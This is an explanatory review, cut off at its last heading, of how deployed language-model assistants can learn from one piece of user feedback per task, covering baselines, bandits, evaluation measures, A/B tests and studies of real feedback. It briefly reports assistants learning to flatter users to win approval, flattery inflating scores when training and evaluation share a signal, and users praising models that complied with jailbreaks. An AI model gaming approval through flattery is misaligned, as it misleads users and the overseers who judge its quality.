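# Improving deployed language-model assistants online from one piece of feedback per task

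## One response and one piece of feedback per task

A language-model assistant is a program that uses a large language model to answer requests in text or carry them out with software tools. Examples include chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service agents. Developers train the model before release, and its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) usually stay fixed until the next version. As Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem point out in *Learning on the Job* (2026), a support agent that solves a customer's unusual problem on Monday has therefore lost the solution by Tuesday. Online improvement means letting the assistant learn from its use, either by updating the weights or by adding an external memory, where text from earlier tasks is stored for the model to read later.

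The usual methods for training on feedback need several responses to the same task so that they can compare better ones with worse ones. But in ordinary use, the assistant gives one response per task and the user reacts once or not at all, a situation called the one-feedback setting.

### The protocol

A deployment of this kind runs as a loop:

1. A task $x$ arrives. It includes the request and any conversation that came before it.
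2. The assistant makes one attempt, $y$. An attempt can be a single reply or a long run of tool calls.
3. The user may react to the attempt, once.
4. The assistant may update, from this reaction alone or from a batch of recent ones.
5. The next task arrives, generally a different one from a different person.

Researchers implement the steps differently. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues) studies writing assistants and uses the user's revision of the draft as the reaction in step 3. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), a system for training agents while they are in service, keeps finished attempts in a buffer and uses each one for several weight updates. The agent learns more from each attempt this way, but it does not get a second attempt at the same task.

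One reason not to ask users to grade a second response is that it is extra work with no benefit to them. Someone who wants an article summarized will read one summary, fix it if necessary and leave. Gao and colleagues note that comparison feedback rarely occurs in practice, and that paying annotators to supply it is expensive.

The other reason is that an agent that has issued a refund or sent an email cannot go back and try something else. Fallah and colleagues define their setting by this limit. Nobody can trivially reset a real environment, so the agent gets one sample per scenario. A developer could build a simulator that resets, but the paper argues that making it large and realistic enough is prohibitively expensive for complex environments. Even when software can undo an action, the user has already seen the first attempt, so a second would take place in a different situation.

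### Policy, reward, baseline and advantage

Reinforcement learning methods train a model on scores for its own attempts. They treat the language model as a policy, which is a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a task $x$, where $\theta$ are the model's weights. The model responds by sampling from this distribution, and the reward $R$ is a number that measures how good the response was.

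A reward alone gives the learner little to go on. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training, takes a reward of 0.7 as an example: it could be a triumph on a brutal question or a fumble on an easy one. So the learner subtracts a baseline $b(x)$, the reward it expected on that task, and what remains is the advantage $A$. In its simplest form the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad A = R - b(x),$$

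with $\eta$ a small step size. A positive advantage makes the sampled response more probable next time, a negative one makes it less probable, and an advantage of zero changes nothing.

The quality of the advantages then depends on how the baseline is estimated. PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older standard method, predicts the baseline with a second network called a critic. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, and its errors carry over directly into the advantages. Comparing attempts at the same task removes the need for a critic.

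### Learning by comparison

One kind of comparison uses human preferences. In the procedure that *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes, the model writes two answers to the same prompt and a human labeller picks the better one. The usual statistical model of that choice, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the probability of preferring $y_1$ depend only on the difference between two hidden rewards:

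$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function that turns any number into a probability.

The other kind needs no human if a program can score the answers. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization) for mathematical reasoning. In GRPO, the model answers the same question many times (64 in the original experiments), and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline.

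Suppose the model tries one problem four times and the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of $1 - 0.5 = +0.5$ and each wrong one gets $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The original formula also divides by the standard deviation of the four rewards, which is also 0.5, so the advantages become +1 and −1. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) drops this division because dividing gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail.

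If the model attempts each task only once, the mean reward is that attempt's own reward, so the advantage is $1 - 1 = 0$ after a success and $0 - 0 = 0$ after a failure. The feedback therefore has no effect on the update. This occasionally happens in larger groups, when all the rewards are equal, but with one attempt per task it happens every time. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a variant that uses the average reward of the *other* attempts as the baseline, but this can't be computed from a single attempt.

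Fallah and colleagues exclude GRPO from their experiments for this reason. The developers of RLinf, a training framework, reached the same conclusion about code completion in *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025). The baseline has to come from another source, such as a critic or an average over past tasks.

### What the shared task cancels

Subtracting the mean reward of four attempts at four *different* tasks gives advantages that are no longer zero. But each advantage then depends partly on how hard its task was, which it wouldn't if all four attempts were at the same task.

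*Direct Preference Optimization* states that adding an amount $f(x)$ that depends only on the prompt to any reward function doesn't change the preferences between answers to that prompt. Both answers' rewards include $f(x)$, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The GRPO advantage has the same property. Adding 10 to all four rewards also raises their mean by 10, so the advantages stay the same. Both methods therefore remove whatever makes a task's scores generally high or low, without having to estimate it.

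With a single rating it stays in. A simple way to write a user's rating is

$$R = q + d + \ell,$$

where $q$ is the quality of the response as an answer to its own task, $d$ is the effect of the task's difficulty (negative for hard tasks) and $\ell$ is the leniency of the rater (negative for strict ones). Exam boards have long used a more careful version, the many-facet Rasch model. In the form that *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives, with words in place of most of the symbols, it reads

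$$\log \frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \text{ability} - \text{difficulty} - \text{severity} - \text{threshold}_k.$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that a particular rater puts a particular person's answer in category $k$, so the left side is the log-odds of that category against the one just below. Each person has an ability, each exam item a difficulty, each rater a severity and each category a threshold. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use a model of this type to separate the quality of AI outputs from the habits of their raters. This requires overlap, such as several raters scoring the same output, and a stream in which each response gets one rating from one user has hardly any overlap.

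An invented example on a five-point scale shows the consequences. A strict user asks for help with three years of contradictory tax records and gets a good answer, $q = 4$. The hard task and the strict user each lower the rating by a point, so it is 2. An easy-going user asks for a birthday message and gets a mediocre one, $q = 3$. The easy task and the generous user each raise the rating by a point, so it is 5. A learner that uses the average of the two ratings, 3.5, as its baseline will suppress the better answer (−1.5) and reinforce the worse one (+1.5). If the strict user had also rated a second tax answer of quality 3, that answer would have received a 1. The better tax answer would then have had the higher rating, because the task and the user lower both ratings by the same two points.

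This does not make learning from single ratings hopeless. If an amount $c$ is added to the reward of *every* possible response to a task, its average effect on the update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[c \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = c \, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = c \, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

because the probabilities always sum to one. Difficulty and leniency therefore average out over a long enough stream, provided that the responses come from the current policy. What they add is noise, and the price of noise is the number of tasks it takes to see through it. The argument covers only influences that are the same for every response. If a rater is generous towards long answers in particular, averaging will not remove the effect, and neither will comparison.

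The sum $q + d + \ell$ also oversimplifies how people judge. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports an experiment in which annotators scored responses both one at a time and in pairs. The two procedures gave different orderings in 58% of 500 comparisons, which the researchers attribute to annotators attending to different qualities when they see two responses together. So even a user who rated two answers on separate days would not quite supply the missing comparison.

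### The forms feedback takes

Ratings are only one of the reactions in step 3, and some of the others contain a good deal more information.

A binary rating, a thumbs up or down, is the least informative kind of feedback. It shows whether the user was content with the response but not why, and it also depends on how hard the task was and how lenient the user is.

An outcome verdict is also a single bit, but it records whether the task succeeded. Tablan and colleagues' real-world examples are a customer confirming that a problem is resolved, a later automatic check passing, and a human reviewer signing off. With an automatic check, the verdict depends much less on leniency, but it still depends on the task's difficulty. After a failure, the learner still does not know what would have worked. Tablan and colleagues' own system writes lessons into an external memory, and after a failed task the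 agent is allowed to record only what to avoid, because it cannot verify an alternative.

A written correction supplies that alternative. It arrives after the work is done, as a resolved ticket, an expert's review or a policy ruling. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) considers the extreme case, in which the feedback always names the best action, whatever the learner did. The learner should then take that action next time, without estimating how good the others are. It doesn't need a baseline because it can see what to do instead.

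Edits come close to this. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the model summarizes an article on farming in a paragraph, and the user cuts it into terse bullet points. The learner receives the text the user wanted and the edit distance between the two versions, which serves as a loss. It also has two responses to one task, although the policy wrote only one. But it doesn't know why the user made the edit. The user may always like bullet points, or may have needed them for one slide.

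Follow-up messages are the least structured kind of feedback. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, represent each exchange as a triple $(x, y, o)$ of history, response and next user message. That message can reveal a factual error, a missed instruction or a dislike of the style. In one of their examples, a user asks for YES or NO, gets a full sentence beginning with "YES", and complains. A careful reader can tell from the complaint that the first word was fine and the rest was the problem, which a thumbs-down would not show. But *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that one message may call for several changes, each right under different conditions, or may give no reliable basis for any. A satisfied user may also close the window without sending a message.

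Finally, feedback can come from the user's behaviour, which takes no extra effort because it is part of the work. RLinf adapted a code editor's plugin so that pressing Tab to take a suggestion counts as acceptance, while making any other edit or going ten seconds without pressing Tab counts as rejection. This yields a reward for each suggestion shown, without a separate model to predict it. However, a suggestion is also recorded as rejected if the programmer has simply stepped away.

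### The contextual bandit

The theory of sequential decisions has a close match for this setting, the contextual bandit. The name comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), where a gambler learns what a machine pays only by playing it. In the definition that *OLIVIA* (2026), a paper on agents that learn while in use, adopts, the learner sees a context $x_n$ in round $n$, chooses an action $a_n$ and receives a reward $r_n$ for that action only. What the other actions would have earned stays hidden. The best action is the one with the highest expected reward in that context,

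$$a_n^* \in \arg\max_{a} \mathbb{E}[r_n \mid x_n, a].$$

Here the context is the task and the action is the whole attempt. The counterpart for learning from preferences is the contextual dueling bandit, where the feedback indicates which of two actions was preferred.

A bandit learner that always gives the response it currently estimates to be best never finds out how good the others are, so it must sometimes explore. In a deployment, each exploratory response goes to a person who wanted the best one available. Because an assistant can choose any possible text, rather than one of a handful of slot-machine levers, it can only make progress if what it learns from one response carries over to similar responses on similar tasks.

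Feedback from users does not always fit the model of a single numerical reward for the chosen action. A correction or an edit contains more information than that reward, and a follow-up message contains no number. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) argues that real interactions rarely provide numerical rewards and mostly return text.

Bandit theory measures success by regret, which *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) defines as the gap between the learner's choices and those of an ideal benchmark. An experimenter can calculate this gap in a simulation because the benchmark is known. Nobody in a live deployment observes the reward a better response would have received, so the feedback that trains the assistant cannot directly show how far it falls short.

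## Training signals and evaluation signals

An assistant's average rating can go up without its answers getting better, and nobody can tell the difference from the ratings alone. Users may have started bringing easier tasks, or the strict raters may have left. The assistant may also have learned to win approval by flattering people, which is roughly why OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025.

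It therefore helps to separate the training signal, which the learner may update on, from the evaluation signal, which someone uses to judge whether the assistant has improved. In the one-feedback setting, the training signal is whatever the user returns. Improvement means better first attempts at *later* tasks, and the evaluation should use a signal the learner hasn't been optimising.

Improving a second attempt at a task is different from improving the first attempt at the next one. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of 600 work assignments arranged in ladders of five, compares agents that submit once per assignment with agents that get diagnostic feedback after a failure and may revise once. Revision raised the share of completed assignments by a median of 5.3 percentage points. Some of this gain comes from repairing the failed assignment itself. Agents must also pass each assignment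 to unlock the next, so repairing a failure gives them more assignments to try. The 5.3-point gain therefore doesn't show whether feedback improved their first attempts at later assignments.

### How studies pair the two signals

The simplest arrangement uses one signal for both training and evaluation. *StreamBench* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2024) turns ordinary datasets into streams of tasks. The agent answers each task once, is told whether the answer was correct, and may update. Its score is its average correctness over the stream. Fallah and colleagues likewise use one automatic verifier for both the rewards and the reported pass rates. Sharing a signal is reasonable when it is close to the truth, as when checking whether a database query returns the right rows. It is much less reasonable when the signal is user approval, because a flattering answer is then rewarded in training and also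 raises the reported score.

In a simulation, the experimenter can train the assistant on the simulated user's reactions and score it with an answer key that the assistant never sees. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) partly separates the training and evaluation signals. In two of its four environments, a simulated science laboratory and a set of faulty database queries, the training reward is the fraction of subgoals or tests that the agent passes, while the reported success rate counts only attempts that pass all of them. An agent that always reached three of four subgoals would earn a reward of 0.75 and a success rate of zero. But the same grader produces both numbers, so its mistakes affect both. One laboratory task has a subgoal that can't match anything the environment outputs, which makes full success impossible.

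A live deployment usually has no answer key, but the developer can train on user ratings and then compare the old and new versions on randomly chosen users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chat system whose developers run such a comparison for every model update. They also track other measures, such as the share of responses that wrongly refuse a request. These extra measures matter because a more flattering version can still win a randomised comparison if the outcome is again a thumbs up.

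### Scoring each task before learning from it

In test-then-train scoring, also called prequential (from "predictive sequential"), a task arrives, the assistant responds, the evaluator records the score, and only then does the learner update. Each task is a test first and training data afterwards. With $s_i = 1$ for a success on task $i$ and 0 for a failure, the average stream success over $N$ tasks is

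$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i.$$

This order stops the assistant from scoring well by memorising answers to tasks it has already seen, but it doesn't prevent flattery, which works just as well on the next task. The choice of evaluation signal therefore still matters.

Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2012), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, studied this kind of scoring for earlier machine-learning systems. They point out that it is pessimistic because the average includes all the mistakes the model made before it had learned much. One remedy is to average over a sliding window of recent tasks. Another is to multiply the weight of older results by a factor such as 0.999 at each step, which behaves roughly like a window of 1,000 tasks. Both reflect the current model better, but they are noisier because they use fewer results. The paper uses a conservative bound that requires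 18,444 observations to get within one percentage point of the true average with 95% probability.

The evaluator can average over the tasks whose outcomes are known, but in a deployment these tasks may not be representative. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, cautions that people who click thumbs up or down are a self-selected group whose conversations may differ from typical ones.

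A fixed test set, run at regular intervals, avoids that problem and gives an unbiased estimate if it is large enough. But users' requests change, so the test set may come to represent tasks they no longer ask for.

### Four measures on one table

Suppose an assistant works through three blocks of tasks and updates only at the end of each block. An evaluator saves a checkpoint, a copy of the assistant at that moment, before the first block and after every block, and tries each checkpoint on all three blocks. These invented figures are the percentages of successful attempts:

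| Checkpoint | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before any feedback) | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| 1 (after block 1) | 60 | 58 | 34 |
| 2 (after block 2) | 65 | 70 | 46 |
| 3 (after block 3) | 50 | 65 | 65 |

Checkpoint 0 handles block 1, checkpoint 1 handles block 2, and checkpoint 2 handles block 3. With blocks of equal size, the average stream success is $(40 + 58 + 46)/3 = 48\%$.

A frozen copy of checkpoint 0 would have averaged $(40 + 50 + 30)/3 = 40\%$ on the same stream, so the average gain from learning is 8 points. The gain is 0 points in block 1, 8 in block 2 and 16 in block 3. The raw score still falls from 58% to 46% between blocks 2 and 3 because block 3 is harder.

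*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) defines gain this way, as a system's reward with accumulated experience minus its reward without it. The subtraction cancels the task's difficulty, as in GRPO, but here only the evaluator makes the comparison. Without a frozen copy to compare against, a strong model that learns nothing can score higher than a weak one that learns a lot. The paper also divides the gain by the room for improvement, which in the table gives $8/(100-40)$, or about 13%.

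Forward transfer measures how well the assistant does on blocks it has not yet trained on. Fallah and colleagues average all such scores from the first update onward, which here gives $(58 + 34 + 46)/3 = 46\%$. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022), from research on image recognition, also averages the scores on future blocks. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) has an older definition that uses only the score on the next block and subtracts a baseline. That baseline is a network with random weights, which would be pointless for a language model because it would produce gibberish. Using checkpoint 0 instead gives $\big((58-50)+(46-30)\big)/2 = 12$ points. The same assistant can therefore have a forward transfer of 46% or 12 points, so readers have to check the formula before comparing papers.

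Forgetting is the drop in score on earlier blocks. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, subtract the current score on a block from the best past one. This gives $65 - 50 = 15$ for block 1 and $70 - 65 = 5$ for block 2, an average of 10 points. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato instead compare the last score with the one immediately after training on the block. This gives changes of −10 and −5, which leave out the earlier improvement on block 1 from training on block 2. The highest of several noisy measurements is usually a little too high, so using the best past score tends to show some forgetting even when the assistant has lost nothing.

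The bottom row averages 60%, well above the 48% stream success, but by then the assistant has trained on all three blocks. The "final" success rate of Fallah and colleagues is also measured after training on the same tasks. Their best method reaches 75.2% on it and 61.2% on forward transfer. *The CLEAR Benchmark* omits scores on past blocks from its streaming protocol because the old test sets have become training data. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato keep a separate test set for each task, so in their setup the lower part of the table is a fair measure of what the model has retained.

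### Many attempts for the evaluator, one for the learner

When an assistant succeeds at a task half the time, one attempt gives a poor estimate of its success rate. The standard error with $k$ attempts is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/k}$, where $p$ is the true success rate, so for $p = 0.5$ it is 0.5 with one attempt and 0.125 with sixteen. An evaluator who can reset the environment may therefore run sixteen attempts and average the results. This stays within the one-feedback setting as long as all sixteen use the same weights and memory, and the learner receives only one attempt and the feedback on it. The evaluator uses the other fifteen only for the score.

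More attempts per task don't make up for having few tasks. Mirtaheri and colleagues sample sixteen attempts per task and run the tasks in five different orders, but each of their four environments contains only 21 to 44 tasks.

The study's scoring is sound because it uses only the first sixteen attempts at each task, before any learning from that task. However, the learner then trains on those attempts and on further ones, 32 per task for GRPO and 48 for self-distillation. The scores therefore measure first attempts by an assistant that has had dozens of tries at every earlier task, whereas a deployed assistant gets one try at each.

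Comparisons between attempts have leaked into a study's training if the learner could not have made the same updates from only one attempt at each task and that attempt's outcome.

| Method | Attempts per task that reach the learner | Effect of leaving only one |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, memory of correct answers | 1 | None |
| Fallah and colleagues, repeated updates on stored attempts | 1 | None |
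| Mirtaheri and colleagues, GRPO | 32 | Every advantage becomes zero |
| Mirtaheri and colleagues, self-distillation | 48 | No successful attempt at the same task to learn from; feedback on failures remains |
| Mirtaheri and colleagues, past attempts kept as text | Up to 32 | No choice among attempts when deciding what to store |
| *Continual Learning Exam*, with revision | Up to 2 | No revision |

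In the fifth row, a memory that stores the best of sixteen attempts benefits from comparing them. This is easy to overlook because the weights never change and the method involves no group average. One of Wu and colleagues' methods passes the test even though three language models share a memory, because they take turns and only one answers each task.

Counting attempts per task can miss the feedback developers use to choose settings and methods. Fallah and colleagues tuned each method's settings by hand. If the tuning runs used the same scenarios as the final ones, the developers had several tries at a stream of tasks that would occur only once in a real deployment. Mirtaheri and colleagues state that they chose the best methods for their summary comparisons after seeing the results, based on average success over five runs, but a developer of a live service has to choose before the tasks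 arrive.

### Comparing two versions on live users

A frozen copy is easy to run in a simulation. In a deployment, each task gets only one response, so the developer runs an A/B test instead, assigning each user at random to the old or the new version and comparing the two groups' averages. Random assignment gives both groups the same expected mix of hard tasks and lenient raters. These influences balance out when the groups are large, though they don't cancel task by task as they do in the gain measure.

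The group has to be very large. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the standard formula for a yes-or-no outcome. The number of ratings per version is

$$n = \frac{2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the difference to detect and $\bar p$ is the average of the two approval rates. The significance level $\alpha$ is the chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and the power $1-\beta$ is the chance of detecting a difference of size $\delta$. At 5% significance and 80% power, the two $z$-values are 1.96 and 0.84. Telling 70% approval from 72% then takes

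$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.71 \times 0.29 \times 2.80^2}{0.02^2} \approx 8{,}070$$

ratings per version. If users rate 2% of interactions, an illustrative rate, that is roughly 400,000 interactions per version. Since $\delta$ enters as a square, a one-point difference needs about four times as many.

Even this is optimistic, because the formula treats every rating as independent. One person's ratings tend to resemble each other, so ten ratings from one user provide less information than ten from different users. Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment planned for a week on 10% of traffic that turned out to need four weeks.

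*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) counts how often users click a "Love" reaction, which only about 0.1% of prompts receive. With a million prompts per version, a rise from 0.1% to 0.1097% gives a test statistic of about 2.1, just past the 1.96 threshold for significance at the 5% level. This calculation treats each prompt as independent, so the result might not be significant if some users contributed many prompts.

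Developers can get more out of the same ratings by predicting the missing ones. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, tested versions of a coding agent whose users rated about 5% of interactions. They trained a model to predict a user's rating from features of the session, such as the user's tone or the agent's failure to follow an instruction. For each version, they then estimated average satisfaction as

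$$\hat\mu = \bar Y_{\text{rated}} + \lambda\,\big(\bar f_{\text{unrated}} - \bar f_{\text{rated}}\big),$$

where $\bar Y$ is the average actual rating, $\bar f$ the average predicted rating and $\lambda$ a weight that reflects how well predictions track ratings. If the unrated sessions look better than the rated ones, the estimate moves up. This narrowed the confidence intervals by nearly 40% on average, which would otherwise take about 2.8 times as many ratings. The predictions may be biased, but the method assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population. That was only roughly true here, since rated sessions contained more messages from the user. An A/B test has a related weakness. If dissatisfied users of the new version leave without rating it, its approval rate will look too high.

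Comparing two versions is also harder when both keep learning during the test. If they train on a shared pool of feedback, each learns from the other's users, and the difference between them no longer shows how either would have done alone. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) calls this symbiosis bias, and *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) analyses it for bandit learners. Training each version only on its own users' feedback avoids the bias, but both then learn from less data than they would after a full release, and the version with fewer users may suffer more. Freezing both versions also avoids the bias, but the test then compares two snapshots instead of two ways of learning.

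### Reusing old feedback

Since live comparisons are so expensive, it would be convenient to score a new model on feedback that the old one has already collected. Importance weighting does this by giving more weight to the responses that the new model is more likely to produce:

$$\hat V_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i R_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x_i)}.$$

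Suppose a support assistant has two possible replies to a question. The old model gives reply A 80% of the time and reply B 20% of the time, and users approve of A in 50% of cases and of B in 90%. Its approval rate is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 58\%$. The new model gives each reply half the time, so A gets the weight $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ and B gets $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$. The weighted average of the old ratings is

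$$0.8 \times 0.625 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 2.5 \times 0.9 = 0.70,$$

which is exactly the new model's approval rate, although no user has seen the new model. This works only if the old model sometimes produced every reply that the new one might give. An old model that always answered A leaves no information about B.

With long text the weights get out of hand. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the weight is a product as well:

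$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

If the new model makes each token 2% more likely, a response of 200 tokens gets a weight of $1.02^{200} \approx 52$. If it makes each token 2% less likely, the weight is $0.98^{200} \approx 0.018$. When one response of the first type is mixed with 999 of the second, it carries about three quarters of the total weight, so the estimate from a thousand ratings depends mostly on one of them. The formula is still correct on average, but a reliable estimate may require more ratings than anyone could collect.

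Fallah and colleagues use the same ratios in training, to correct updates when the model has changed since it wrote a stored response. They apply the ratio to each token separately and clip it, which limits how much an old response can change the model. Clipping also biases any estimate of the new model's expected reward made from these ratios. Training can tolerate some bias if the updates still improve the model, but an evaluation needs an accurate estimate. Even so, training with one of their methods became unstable when the system kept attempts for 50 updates, although keeping them for up to 25 improved results.

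## What feedback users give in practice

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for feedback in 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT models. They had a language model judge from each response and the user's next message whether the user was satisfied. About 82% of the messages expressed no clear opinion, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The researchers then read 200 of the messages. Of those with no clear opinion, 86% were new requests unrelated to the previous response. The rest continued the topic, which people do after both good and bad answers.

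Even 18% is too high as a share of all responses, because the sample contains only responses that users replied to. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant used inside Google, covering 372 developers and about 36,000 turns. A third of the conversations had only one request. The developers clicked thumbs up or down on about 200 turns, or 0.6%. Their messages contained feedback more often, with a language model classifying about 7% of turns as negative and 1% as positive.

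### What counts as feedback

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, also used WildChat but got a very different figure. They hand-labelled every message in 34 conversations and found feedback in about nine out of ten follow-ups. In a second set, from LMSYS (conversations on a website where people compare chatbots), the share was about seven out of ten.

Liu and colleagues report more feedback mainly because they define it more broadly. They count four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake, pointing out a mistake and saying how to fix it, and asking for something that was missing. "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" is feedback under this definition. Peng and colleagues told their labelling model to treat follow-up questions without a clear sign of approval or disapproval as neutral. The samples also differ. Nearly half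 of the WildChat follow-ups that Liu and colleagues labelled came from the fifth turn or later, when feedback is more common, and they reused LMSYS conversations in which earlier researchers had found feedback.

Depending on the definition, the same logs can appear to contain almost no feedback or to be nearly full of it. The broad definition gives a learner more data, but much of it is weak evidence that the response was bad. For example, a user who asks for a label on the y-axis may still be happy with the plot.

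### Labels from another language model

Hand-labelling doesn't scale, so most counts of feedback rely on a model to classify the user's words. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages they had marked as feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged were actually feedback. The labels from Nam and colleagues' model matched those of human readers in 75% of cases. Their model also labelled pasted error messages as anger until they added a step to separate the error text from the developer's own words.

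Human readers are only a substitute for the user, though. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 conversations in which ChatGPT users had themselves marked the responses that disappointed them. Of 824 user messages, 17.8% followed such a response. The paper tested how well different models could pick out these messages. The score is roughly the share of flagged messages that are correct, averaged as the detector becomes less strict, and random guessing scores 17.8%. GPT-5.1 scored 26% when it saw only the user's message and about 20% when it also saw the response. Small models trained for the task reached 33%. The dataset is small, but the results suggest that much dissatisfaction doesn't show in the user's next message in a way that a model can recognise.

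Some of the "user feedback" in Peng and colleagues' training set may also be the opinion of the labelling model, gpt-oss-120b. They labelled this set with a second prompt, which has five levels of satisfaction. If the user's message is unclear, the prompt allows the model to look at the response itself and record a positive reaction if the response is good or a negative one if it is poor.

### Unjustified complaints and misplaced praise

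Some clear feedback would also teach the assistant the wrong behavior. Peng and colleagues noticed users complaining when the assistant had rightly refused a harmful request. They corrected 572 such labels in a training set of about 186,000. When they trained a reward model (a model that predicts how users would rate a response) without these corrections, its accuracy at preferring a correct refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. These complaints are rare, but they all count against correct refusals, and they concern a narrow set of requests with little other feedback to offset them.

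Refusals don't explain most negative feedback. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were about as common before complaints as before praise or in a random sample.

Praise has a similar problem. Liu and colleagues scored users' requests on seven qualities, such as how specific they were. On LMSYS, requests that led to praise averaged 0.18, compared with 0.23 for those that led to complaints and 0.31 for random ones. Many of the praised responses came from "jailbreaks", in which users tried to get a model to break its rules and encouraged it when it complied. In WildChat, the three averages were almost equal, between 0.31 and 0.33. People visit the LMSYS site to test models, which may be why jailbreak attempts are more common there.

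Other complaints are fair but reflect only one user's preferences. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The paper filters real complaints with a model, which classified only 48% as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The rest could help an assistant adapt to the person who made them, but would mislead a model that serves everyone.

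### Whether complaints help

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of complaints is useful for training. They had GPT-4o-mini write two sets of replacements for responses that users had complained about, one from the original request alone and one after also reading the first response and the complaint. They then trained two small models on 20,000 replacements of each kind. These are the results for WildChat on MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 short questions, and WildBench, a benchmark of longer, harder requests. The two benchmarks use different scales.

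| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Replacements written without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Replacements written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved results on the short questions but worsened them on the long ones. One explanation the researchers offer is that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows the requests less closely. They also tried ignoring what the feedback said and just making praised responses more likely and criticised ones less likely. With WildChat data, this raised Mistral's WildBench score to 11.7 but lowered Vicuna's to 24.3.

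Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that automatic evaluation hides the value of feedback. They took good answers to 500 difficult requests and had a model introduce four kinds of error, such as reversing cause and effect or leaving out a crucial detail. The same model and a smaller one then revised the faulty answers, with or without simulated feedback explaining the fix, and a stronger model checked whether the error was gone. This feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96%. With 1,000 real complaints, the rate rose from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. In the simulated cases, telling the models only that something was wrong raised the rate by 3 points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller.

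The researchers then selected the cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem and asked the stronger model which revision was better. For the larger model's revisions of real conversations, it chose the fixed one 34% of the time. Models were also worse at judging errors they could not have corrected without help. A user's complaint may therefore contain information that a model cannot recover by rereading the conversation. The evidence from real conversations is weaker than the evidence from simulated errors, because people who checked the automatic verdicts on whether a problem was fixed agreed with them only slightly more often than chance.

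The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a complaint can be very useful for fixing one response and still be poor material for training on other tasks. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained no model. They measured the repair of a response that a user had already seen, whereas the benchmark scores in the table measure responses to other people's requests. Liu and colleagues also found that an automatic scorer tended to rate rewrites higher when they were made without the complaint, which may be due to bias in the scorer. A judge that overlooks corrections could hide a gain on WildBench, but this doesn't easily explain why Mistral's score was 20 points lower.

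### Why users say so little

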